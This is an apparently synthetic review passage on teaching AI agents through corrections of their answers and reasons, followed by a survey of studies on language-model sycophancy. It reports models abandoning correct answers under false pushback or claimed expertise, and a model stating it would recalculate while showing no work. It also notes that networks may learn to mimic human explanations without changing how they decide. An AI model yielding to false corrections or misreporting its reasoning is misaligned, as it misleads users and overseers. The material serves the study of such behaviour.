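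The critic was unreliable too. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. It had accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small, and a stronger language model might do better. Another option is to ask the person who described the task what she meant, but their system takes her description only once. They leave a version that explains its PDDL to her and revises it in dialogue for future work.

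## What is gained when a person corrects the agent's reasons as well as its answer?

A planning model states each precondition separately, so a robot can correct one by editing a single line. A neural network stores what it has learned across a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents "driving requires a tucked arm". People usually correct a network by training it further on right answers, but it can learn to give those answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

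*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that named animals and buses in photographs. In its data, only pictures of horses had a source tag in the bottom left corner, and the network had learned to rely on the tag. Someone who checked only its answers would have seen correctly named horses, but someone who also saw which part of the picture it relied on could object that the tag has nothing to do with horses.

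### What answers alone can't teach

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced explanatory interactive learning, a training method built around this kind of objection. An earlier system, EluciDebug, let people edit its reasons directly, but only because it used a simple classifier with one readable weight per word. Teso and Kersting wanted a method that would work with any classifier. In each round, the learner chooses an example, predicts its label, and shows which parts of the example most influenced the prediction. The person's reply depends on which of three cases applies.

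| Learner's answer | Learner's reason | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Assumed to be wrong | The right answer |
| Right | Wrong | A correction to the reason, such as a list of the parts that are irrelevant |

Ordinary training would count the last case as a success.

One experiment shows what correcting a learner's reasons can add to correcting its answers. The learner had to classify grids of 25 coloured squares. A grid was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle squares of its top row all had different colours. In every grid in the data, either both rules held or neither did, so labels alone could not show which rule the teacher had in mind. Correcting the learner's reasons gave it that information by marking the squares that the teacher's rule didn't use.

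The corrections clearly moved one learner, whose training favoured using only a few features, towards whichever rule the teacher had chosen. They had little effect on a second learner, which tended to spread its weight over many features and could keep using both rules at once. A corrected reason therefore helps only if the learner is built to favour the kind of rule the person means.

### Made-up counterexamples

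Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, turns a corrected reason into extra training examples. Given the horse photograph, it would make several copies, keep the label "horse", and replace the tag with something different in each. It would then retrain the network on the enlarged set. Because the label stays the same whatever is in the corner, the retrained network is less likely to rely on the tag.

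A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it scores an example as

f(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *b*

where φ₁ is a relevant feature, φ₂ is an irrelevant one, and training sets *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. CAIPI makes two copies of an example that differ only in φ₂, which is 2 in one copy and 5 in the other. If training pushes both copies to the same score, then 2*w*₂ = 5*w*₂, which is possible only if *w*₂ = 0. In practice the scores are only roughly equal, so the counterexamples shrink *w*₂ without always removing it.

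Teso and Kersting tested the method on a network using pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly without corrections, and 82% with a single counterexample for each training picture. A program supplied the corrections and identified the irrelevant patches without error.

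### A penalty for looking in the wrong place

Counterexamples take up storage, and the network has to train on all of them. Schramowski and colleagues also used a second method, adapted from one that Andrew Ross and colleagues published in 2017. It leaves the examples alone and changes what the network is trained to minimise:

`L = − Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ  +  λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂h_nd Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ )²  +  λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²`

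The first and last terms are standard. The first penalises wrong answers. For example *n* and class *k*, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class, and *c*ₖ adjusts for classes with few examples. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The middle term penalises wrong reasons. *h*_nd is the network's internal signal for region *d* of the picture, and the derivative measures how much the network's predictions would change if that signal changed slightly. *A*_nd is the person's correction, which is 1 for a region she has marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other, so only marked regions add to the penalty. Because the product is squared, the penalty grows quickly as the network relies more on a marked region. The number λ₁ sets how much reasons count relative to answers.

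Schramowski and colleagues used this penalty on a network trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. Its inputs were hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, of leaf discs lying on a nutrient gel. The network was right 99% of the time, which made the team suspicious. They examined its reasons and found that it identified infected leaves from the gel. A plant biologist judged the background irrelevant in every image, so the team marked all of it and retrained the network.

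| Images used for testing | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

These percentages give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network did slightly worse on the original images because it could no longer use the gel, but much better in the hardest test. With ordinary colour photographs, the correction never fully stopped the network from using the background. These images contain less information about the leaf, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

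The biologist gave one general verdict, which the researchers applied to every image, so this was hardly a dialogue. The approach worked because the gel was irrelevant in every image. If a correction held for only some images, someone would need to mark them one by one.

### Does a better reason mean better behaviour?

Researchers have since proposed several other penalties. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* describes one that accounts for how parts of the input interact, and another that rewards a network for using relevant regions instead of penalizing it for using irrelevant ones. It also cites a comparison in which no method performed best on every test.

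A network might also learn to produce explanations that match the person's without changing how it decides. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested for this by adding misleading shortcuts to images, some confined to one spot and others spread across the background or the whole picture. Whether a method changed the network's behaviour depended strongly on how it used the human explanations. The clearest gains came from altering the training data, much as CAIPI does, and only when the shortcut could be separated from the object. Accuracy then rose by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. This is far less than the gain on the clothing pictures, so the early results may overstate the benefit.

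Highlighting parts of an image is also an imprecise way to state a reason. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* gives the example of a highlighted red sports car. The highlight doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the object being a car, being a sports car, or being red. A person who objects to the highlight could be rejecting any of these.

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by basing the explanations on a causal model, which describes what causes what. When an answer is right but its explanation is wrong, the person returns an improved explanation, meant to bring the learner's causal model closer to the true one. This resembles editing an action's effects in a planning model.

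### Naming toy trucks

A learner can also state its reasons in words. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) taught a program to tell types of toy truck apart by their parts, such as a dump truck's dumper or a missile truck's rocket launcher. The learner doesn't know at first which types exist or which parts belong to each, and it isn't good at recognising the parts.

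The teacher shows the learner a truck and asks what kind it is. If the answer is right, the exchange ends. If the learner answers "dump truck", the teacher says that this is a missile truck and asks why the learner thought otherwise. The learner points to part of the truck and says it mistook that part for a dumper.

This answer shows whether the learner misidentified the part or identified it correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In the first case, the teacher says, "This is not a dumper." In the second, if the truck is actually a container truck, for example, the teacher confirms that the part is a dumper, then explains that container trucks have dumpers too and that the two types have different cabins.

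The learner stores these corrections in an exemplar store, which holds positive and negative examples of each type of truck and each part, and a rule base, which holds general statements such as "dump trucks have dumpers".

| Teacher's correction | What the learner stores | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not a dump truck. This is a missile truck." | The truck, as a negative example of dump trucks and a positive example of missile trucks | How it recognises whole trucks |
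| "This is not a dumper." | The part it pointed to, as a negative example of dumpers | How it recognises dumpers on any truck |
| The two types have different cabins | A rule for each type about its cabin | Which parts it looks for, and what it concludes from them |

If the Fetch drives off with its arm out, its answer to the same question would show whether it has a wrong record of its arm or is missing a precondition.

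The corrections take effect immediately because the learner doesn't retrain its neural network. It decides whether a part is a dumper by comparing the part with stored examples and giving more weight to the most similar ones, so a new negative example affects its next decision about a similar part.

The rules then connect parts to trucks. The learner combines what it sees with its rules in a probabilistic model, where recognising a dumper makes "dump truck" more likely. It relies heavily on the rules but can override one. To explain an answer, it searches for visible evidence that was sufficient for its conclusion. It leaves out reasons like "it looked like a dump truck" because the teacher couldn't act on them. If it has no other reason, or no relevant rule yet, it replies that it can't explain, and the teacher tells it which parts distinguish the two types.

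### What the trucks experiment found

Park and colleagues compared three strategies. In the first, the teacher corrected only the name of the truck. In the second, the teacher also supplied rules, but the learner never explained its answers, so the teacher could not correct its mistakes about parts. The third was the full dialogue.

Each run had 120 trucks, and the score was the number the learner got wrong. Park and colleagues repeated every condition with 30 random sequences. They also varied the learner's initial accuracy at recognising parts, which averaged 75%, 89% or 98%. The teacher was a program that followed the dialogue rules, and the trucks were computer-generated images.

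The easier task had four types of truck, and the load alone was enough to tell them apart. Learners that started with poor part recognition made the fewest mistakes with the full dialogue, more with rules alone, and the most with only the names. All these differences were statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻⁶), meaning that gaps this large would almost never arise if the strategies were equally good.

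The harder task had five types, and the learner sometimes had to compare cabins, which looked alike and came in various colours.

| Part recognition at the start | Rules alone, compared with names only | *p*-value for the full dialogue's advantage over rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | More mistakes | 0.015 |
| 89% | Fewer mistakes | 0.005 |
| 98% | Fewer mistakes | 0.187 |

A correct rule can therefore make a learner less accurate. If a learner used only the cabin to choose between two types of truck, but misread the cabin a quarter of the time, it would misname a quarter of those trucks. It might have done better by judging the whole truck. Correcting the learner's reasons helps because it also teaches the learner to recognise the parts that the rules mention.

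When the learner started with 98% accuracy, the full dialogue had no statistically significant advantage over rules alone. The learner had few mistakes about parts left to correct. At 75%, the full dialogue did better than correcting only the names, an advantage Park and colleagues describe as marginal. They conclude that rules must be combined with explanations to guarantee an improvement whatever the learner's starting quality, but two sets of toy trucks are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

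The score also doesn't include the teacher's effort. The full dialogue takes more turns per mistake than a bare correction, so a teacher with half an hour might get through fewer trucks, as EluciDebug's users got through fewer messages.

The dialogue also fails to correct right answers given for wrong reasons, the case that Teso and Kersting cared about most. The teacher asks for a reason only after a wrong answer, so a learner that names a truck correctly because it misidentified another part as a dumper receives no correction. It may even reinforce the mistake, because when it gives a right answer with low confidence, it stores the parts it identified as positive examples. Asking for a reason after some right answers as well would expose these errors, but the teacher would have to ask more questions.

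### What "no, gently" implies

A correction can convey more than its words state. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that wipes a table. The robot should wipe up almonds slowly and gently so that they don't scatter, and marker pen quickly and firmly. At first it doesn't know the words "almonds" or "gently", or which way of wiping suits which substance.

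Suppose the robot has just wiped something and the teacher says, "No, wipe almonds gently." Besides learning the rule, the robot can infer that the substance on the table was almonds, since the rule would otherwise be irrelevant, and that it didn't wipe gently, since the teacher would otherwise have had nothing to correct. It therefore gains an example of almonds and an example of wiping that isn't gentle. If the teacher says "yes", the robot can infer that it followed every rule that applied, which gives it an example of the right manner.

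"No, gently" is harder for the agent to use because it leaves out the reason. Appelgren and Lascarides studied such partial corrections in a simplified task where an agent acts on coloured shapes and the rules depend on colour, shape or both. If the agent acts slowly on a red square and the teacher says, "No, do it quickly," the rule could apply to all red things, all squares or only red squares.

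The agent keeps a score for each possible rule, α / (α + β), where α counts the evidence for the rule and β the evidence against it. Suppose both counts start at 1 and the agent is certain about colours.

| What happens | "Red things quickly" | "Squares quickly" | "Red squares quickly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red square, done slowly: "No, do it quickly" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
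| Red circle, done slowly: "Yes" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Blue square, done slowly: "Yes" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The rule about red squares now has the highest score, although the teacher has never stated it. When the agent isn't sure that an object is red, it adds the probability that the object is red instead of 1.

In the experiments, agents faced 100 situations in each of five trials. The table gives the average number of mistakes.

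| What the agent learned from | Every rule stated in full | Half the rules stated only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it acted at random) | 16 | 31 |
| Only whether the teacher said "yes" or "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Corrections but not "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Everything except examples of the wrong manner | 10 | 22 |
| Everything | 5 | 11 |

Agents that used the full content of corrections made significantly fewer mistakes than those that used only "yes" and "no". The number of mistakes about doubled in the experiment with partial corrections, but that experiment used different rules, and even the agent that learned nothing made about twice as many mistakes in it. The results therefore show that an agent can still learn when the teacher leaves out the reason, but not how many more mistakes it makes as a result.

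The Fetch could make the same kind of inference. If it starts to drive and hears "No, tuck your arm first," it can infer that its arm isn't tucked and that some rule requires it to be tucked now. It can't tell whether the rule covers every trip or only trips when it's carrying something, and asking would be safer than finding out by driving.

People can also explain a difference between two cases. Dix and colleagues consider a person who says that two similar examples belong in different classes because some property is much larger in one of them. If a system treated this as two separate reasons, one for each example, it would lose the implication that whatever the examples share doesn't explain the difference. One system described in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* picks pairs of classes that it tends to confuse, asks a person how to tell them apart, and converts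 the answers into rules.

### Showing a chain of beliefs

The reasons a language model states may have played no part in producing its answer, in which case correcting them would not change the answer. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) deals with this by making the answer depend on the stated reasons.

Their system turns each possible answer to a question into a statement, and a language model generates premises from which the statement should follow. The system then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. It treats a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. A one-step chain gets the score

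score = *s*(*p*₁) × *s*(*p*₂) × … × *s*(step)

where *s*(*p*ᵢ) is the model's confidence in premise *i* and *s*(step) is its confidence that the conclusion follows. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two premises and 0.95 in the step, the score is about 0.68. The system can support a premise with further premises if that raises the score, and it gives the answer with the highest-scoring chain.

Using chains had little effect on accuracy. On two sets of science questions, the system answered about 75% correctly with chains, and the model answered 75.2% and 74.1% correctly without them. Six annotators read 100 chains given for correct answers and judged that the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70% of them, compared with 34% of an earlier system's explanations.

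Seeing an agent's beliefs doesn't always reveal a false one to correct. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model answered correctly without a chain but the system got wrong with one. A false belief caused the error in a third of them. In almost half, the reasoning was at fault, and the chain often just restated its conclusion in other words, which gave the person nothing specific to deny. The remaining questions were faulty.

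### Storing corrections for later questions

*Entailer* describes only a hypothetical dialogue about a wrong belief. The same three researchers later built a working version, TeachMe, and describe it in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022). In one example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. The system says yes, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. The system accepts this but still says yes, this time because a magnet can attract copper. This second explanation exposes the false belief. The user rejects it, and the system then answers correctly.

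TeachMe stores both corrections as sentences. When someone later asks about a copper pan, it retrieves up to five stored sentences that share words with the question. It gives these to the language model as context and makes the model try chains that begin with each of them. The model can still reject such a chain if it doesn't judge the rest to be true.

The model's weights never change, so its old belief about copper remains and can return whenever the search misses the correction. In a sample of 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after simulated teaching, the search failed to find a relevant stored fact for 27. A robot with this kind of memory might store "Tuck your arm before you drive" and fail to find it when asked to take a block to the kitchen, because the instruction and the request share no important words. An edit to a planning model avoids this problem because the planner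 doesn't have to search for the edit.

In the simulated test, a program supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe answered a training question incorrectly. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set and from 73.6% to 75.9% on the other. Supplying the key fact for every training question would have added only about one more percentage point. Not every improvement came from better reasoning, since 12 of 50 answers that changed from wrong to right relied on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent chain of reasoning.

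Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also asked eight people from their own organisation to teach the system. Each corrected its answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 other questions then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight people, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The test questions depended on the same five scientific facts as the training questions, so the experiment shows that a correction can improve answers to closely related questions, but not how much it helps with less related ones.

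About 61% of TeachMe users' actions supplied a new or missing fact, while only 12% marked a stated fact as false. In the study of people training an income classifier, by contrast, only one participant proposed adding a feature that the model had left out. TeachMe's users may have noticed missing information more easily because they knew the right answer and could see an argument that did not lead to it.

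A true correction can also do harm when the system applies it to the wrong question. One user taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which helped it answer a question about birds. The system later retrieved the same fact when asked which animal uses gills to breathe. It had previously chosen salmon, but the irrelevant fact shifted its confidence just enough to make it choose penguins. This risk may grow as the memory fills. The largest memory in these experiments held about 2,000 facts, and TeachMe has no way to resolve conflicts between them.

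Other systems have stored corrections alongside a model instead of changing it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* describes one that shows rules to the user, such as a minimum age for a loan, and records the user's edits as a layer on top of the original classifier. The edits take effect without retraining, but the results get worse when the behaviour the user wants is too different from what the classifier has learned.

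*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) tested a more direct way of correcting what a system has learned. Twenty people taught a system collaborative physical activities by demonstrating them and describing what they were doing. The system represented each activity as a program and used its own narrated demonstrations to show people what it had learned. People could correct these demonstrations with narrated demonstrations of their own, and 18 of the 20 found the corrections easy to make.

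Sixteen of the participants had time for only one round of corrections. The programs became 16.68% more complete on average (*p* = 0.03). Their correctness rose by 6.87%, but this could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.10). The study had too few people and too little time to show whether further rounds would have fixed the remaining errors. Unlike the experiments with toy trucks and coloured shapes, though, it provides evidence from real users that people can improve what a system has learned when the system explains it in a form they can also use to reply.

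## How readily do agents accept false corrections?

A person who corrects an agent may be mistaken. Suppose the Fetch has a correct model, in which driving requires a tucked arm and a crouch. A visitor watches it tuck its arm and says, "You don't need to do that. Just pick up the block and go." If the robot changes its model to agree with her, it will drive off with its arm out on this trip and later ones.

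### Methods that trust the person

Several methods for correcting agents don't consider false corrections. Dung and Son assume that both parties to the dialogue are truthful, Park and colleagues assume that the teacher's rules about toy trucks are correct, and Appelgren and Lascarides assume that the teacher's remarks are true. Each method's design still shows what it would do with a false correction.

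Dung and Son's robot never changes its own model, so it would keep the correct one and explain to the visitor what driving requires. Someone who lied to this robot could mislead it only about what she herself believes. But this is a poor defence, because the robot would ignore true corrections too.

A repair program treats every plan it receives as a requirement, so it would look for the fewest edits that allow the visitor's plan (pick up, move, put down). Two edits are enough, such as deleting both preconditions of "move".

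With the toy trucks, the damage from a false correction would depend on its kind. If the teacher wrongly said, "This is not a dumper," the learner would store one bad example, which would mainly affect its judgement of similar parts. A false rule about which trucks have dumpers could affect every truck on which the learner saw a dumper.

The table-wiping robot would draw further false conclusions. Suppose the teacher mistakes marker pen on the table for almonds and says, "No, wipe almonds gently." The rule is true, but the robot would infer that the marker pen was almonds and store it as an example of almonds. An agent that infers more from each correction learns faster from an accurate teacher, but it also picks up more errors from a mistaken one.

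Appelgren and Lascarides' scoring of possible rules does allow for recovery, because later evidence against a false rule lowers its score again.

In all these systems, the method determines in advance what happens to a false correction. A language model has no explicit rule for when to accept one, so researchers have to measure how often it does.

### Regressive and progressive change

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to adopt what the user says whether or not it is true. Researchers usually test for it by asking a question, disputing the model's answer, and seeing whether the model changes it. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is called regressive, and the reverse is called progressive.

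Many studies report only how often a model changes its answer, which can leave out important information. In a constructed example, three agents each answer 200 yes-or-no questions, half of them correctly, and a user disputes every answer.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressive changes, out of 100 right answers | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| Progressive changes, out of 100 wrong answers | 55 | 30 | 5 |
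| All changed answers, out of 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 75% | 50% | 25% |

All three agents changed 30% of their answers. Agent A is open to correction and hard to mislead, Agent B changes its answers whether they are right or wrong, and Agent C mostly changes its answers when they are right.

The effect on accuracy also depends on which answers people dispute. If a share *a* of the disputed answers were right, *P* is the progressive rate and *R* is the regressive rate, then

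change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *P* − *a* × *R*

If half of the disputed answers are initially right, Agent B's accuracy on them does not change. If 90% are initially right, its accuracy on them falls by 24 percentage points. To avoid losing accuracy, an agent that is usually correct therefore needs a much lower regressive rate than one that is often wrong.

### Reasons, tone and setting

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions from five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, they picked questions that another model had answered differently and used the other model's answer or reasoning as the user's rebuttal. About half of the original answers were right, and when the original answer was wrong, the rebuttal always gave the right one.

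They also tested the disagreement outside a conversation, with a side-by-side comparison. Each model was given the question, its own answer and the opposing answer in a single prompt, and had to choose the more accurate answer. The table gives averages over the eight models. The side-by-side averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| How the model met the opposing answer | Regressive rate | Progressive rate |
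|---|---|---|
| Formal rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal rebuttal with half the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 31.1% | 55.7% |

Adding reasons made a formal rebuttal more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but the quality of the reasons also mattered. When another language model scored the arguments in 319 of these disagreements, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher on average than the original arguments, while unsuccessful ones scored lower.

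The blunt sentence "The answer should be …" persuaded the models far more than a formal rebuttal that gave the same answer without reasons. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the formal version also included an instruction for the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

Seven of the eight models gave in more often in conversation than in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers after a full rebuttal but only 13.4% in the comparison. The exception, GPT-4o mini, did worse in the comparison.

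In every condition, the models were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Half of the original answers were wrong, so even the blunt rebuttal raised accuracy, from 50% to about 59%. If 90% of the original answers had been right, the same rates of giving up right and wrong answers would have lowered accuracy to about 31%.

The rates might differ for easier questions, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed, and a model may be less likely to change its answer to an easier one. The rates might also differ for newer models, since the ones tested are from 2024 and 2025.

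### Objections with and without an answer

A person who objects to an answer may know only that something is wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the objection from the answer that often comes with it. The main experiment asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 200 trivia questions, of which it first got 119 right and 81 wrong. These first answers were the same in every condition, and only the user's next message varied.

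| The user's next message | Right answers that became wrong, out of 119 | Wrong answers that became right, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Tells it that it is correct | 8 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

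After the bare objection, which offered no alternative answer, about 60% of the model's right answers became wrong and about 15% of its wrong answers became right, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. When the user supplied an answer, the model tended to adopt it, even if the user hadn't said that the model's own answer was wrong. When the user supplied the right answer, the model sometimes seemed to change from a right answer to a wrong one, but most of these cases were scoring errors.

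In Tran's test, a wrong answer did more damage on its own than with an explicit objection, so the objection wasn't what made the false answer persuasive. Tran doesn't establish the reason for the difference.

Asking repeatedly repaired only two of the 81 wrong answers by the fifth turn, and starting a new conversation repaired none. When the user later stated the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the 81, depending on the wording. Follow-up tests on three other models gave broadly similar results.

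Models differed much more in how well they resisted false answers than in how readily they accepted true ones. When the user objected to trivia answers and supplied the right ones, Phi-4 corrected 50 answers and Llama-3-8B corrected 48. When the user supplied wrong answers, Phi-4 gave up 8 right answers and Llama-3-8B gave up 56. A model can therefore resist many false corrections and still accept true ones.

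These models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters in the main tests, and the questions needed only short answers. If larger agents behave similarly, a person who tells an agent only that its plan will fail may do more harm than good. A repair program can use that objection to look for possible faults, but a language model may just produce a different plan.

### Recomputing or giving in

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, so the study also included a matched control without the pushback. Huang and Zhang measured the pushback's effect as the difference in how often the answer changed between the two conditions.

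One study used 240 moral questions to compare how models responded to users who stated the opposite opinion and users who disputed the answer without giving another. It ranked ten of the models by how far each kind of pushback moved them, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. A fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. A single sycophancy score would therefore depend heavily on which kind of pushback the test used.

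Both kinds of pushback had more effect when a model was uncertain. The effect of each was nearly 40 percentage points larger on questions the model answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way. But there were so many consistently answered questions that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by the opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't give way to either kind of pushback, however uncertain it was.

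The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models calculations to follow step by step. Two models that changed their answers under pressure behaved very differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. Numerical work appeared in 15% of its replies in the control and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite kinds of pushback. Most of the replies that showed work ended with the right answer. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, the model gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones.

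When given the same opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When its replies showed no work, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one case, it wrote that it would recalculate, but showed no calculation and replaced its right answer with a wrong one.

An agent's saying that it has reconsidered is therefore poor evidence that it actually did. Huang and Zhang could examine only the visible replies. They also ran most of the models without extended reasoning, and those models might do better with it.

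### False medical claims

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, studied false corrections in isolation. They took 500 medical questions and had a language model write one plausible false claim about each, which a physician checked. The user made the claim either in the first message or after the model had answered correctly. The user identified as a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician, and cited no source, one invented article, or invented guidelines. With repetitions, this made 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models.

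| Support for the false claim | Accepted when it came first | Accepted after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| All trials | 2.53% | 6.99% |

The models accepted false claims more often when the claims came after a correct answer than when they came before any answer. SycEval, an earlier benchmark that drew on the same collection of medical questions, found the opposite, so the effect of timing remains unsettled. The two settings also measure slightly different things, because only a claim made after the model answers requires it to abandon an answer it has given.

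In the second setting, the rate ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the replies, including its own, which weakens the comparison, but its grades agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480.

The models accepted false corrections more often when the user claimed expertise. After answering correctly, they accepted 5.05% of false claims from users presented as laypeople and 9.01% from users presented as physicians. Deferring to a physician is often sensible, but the models had no evidence of the user's expertise beyond the user's own claim.

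Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions gave limited protection against false corrections. Models that had first answered correctly still accepted 6.30% of the false claims when they had the verified answer, compared with 7.80% when they did not.

Invented sources made a false rebuttal less persuasive on average, whereas Kim and Khashabi found that reasons make rebuttals more persuasive. These findings may not conflict, because Kim and Khashabi's models read an argument that another model had used to reach its answer, while the medical users cited sources without presenting an argument.

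Ping and colleagues found a possible explanation in the written reasoning of two models. When the user cited invented sources, the models spent about 24% of their reasoning assessing the user's claim if it followed an answer and about 18% if it came with the question, so they may have examined the sources more closely in the first case. The effect also varied by model. One invented article made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to give up a correct answer, not less.

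The model accepted the false claim more often when it spent more of its reasoning on its own earlier answer. When that share exceeded 40%, it accepted the claim about 77% of the time. Such cases were rare, and the correlation doesn't show that reflecting on the earlier answer caused the model to accept the claim. A model that was already starting to accept the claim might also write more about its earlier answer.

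The medical rates are far lower than Kim and Khashabi's. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Kim and Khashabi chose questions on which models disagreed, and Huang and Zhang found that pushback has the most effect when a model is uncertain. An agent's rate of accepting false corrections on one task is therefore hard to predict from a test on another.

### Where sycophancy comes from

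The most common explanation for why agents accept false corrections is preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to produce responses that people, or models trained on people's choices, prefer. Earlier research found that both people and these models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response, so this stage could teach a model to agree.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then learned from example responses to instructions, and then had preference training. The table gives two of the measures for each stage: the regressive rate after rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions, and how often the model agreed with the user's stated opinions.

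| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressive rate after text prediction | 65.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Regressive rate after instruction examples | 53.4% | 60.5% | 50.9% |
| Regressive rate after preference training | 48.0% | 63.8% | 45.1% |
| Agreement with opinions after text prediction | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Agreement with opinions after instruction examples | 91.8% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
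| Agreement with opinions after preference training | 91.8% | 81.8% | 92.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across these two measures and a third, which covered flattering advice, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that preference training wasn't the main cause in these models, but it may still have contributed. Developers often use larger, preference-trained models to write instruction examples, so a small model could pick up the effects of preference training from those examples at an earlier stage, a possibility Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that preferred responses activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did.

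The high regressive rates after text prediction may also arise because a model at that stage can be inconsistent. Without a control like Huang and Zhang's, it is hard to tell whether the model changed its answer because of the user or would have changed it anyway.

During training, agreement with opinions rose, while the regressive rate on factual questions was lower at the end than at the start. This suggests that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may be partly separate behaviours.

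Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for such a separation inside two models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise one kind of sycophancy from a model's internal signals, then tested it on the other kind. On their measure, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier learned from and was tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
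|---|---|---|
| Facts, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The classifier transferred well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. Baez and colleagues found the same difference when they altered internal signals to make the models more or less sycophantic. Gemma therefore seems to use much the same internal pattern for both kinds of sycophancy, while Llama uses more distinct ones.

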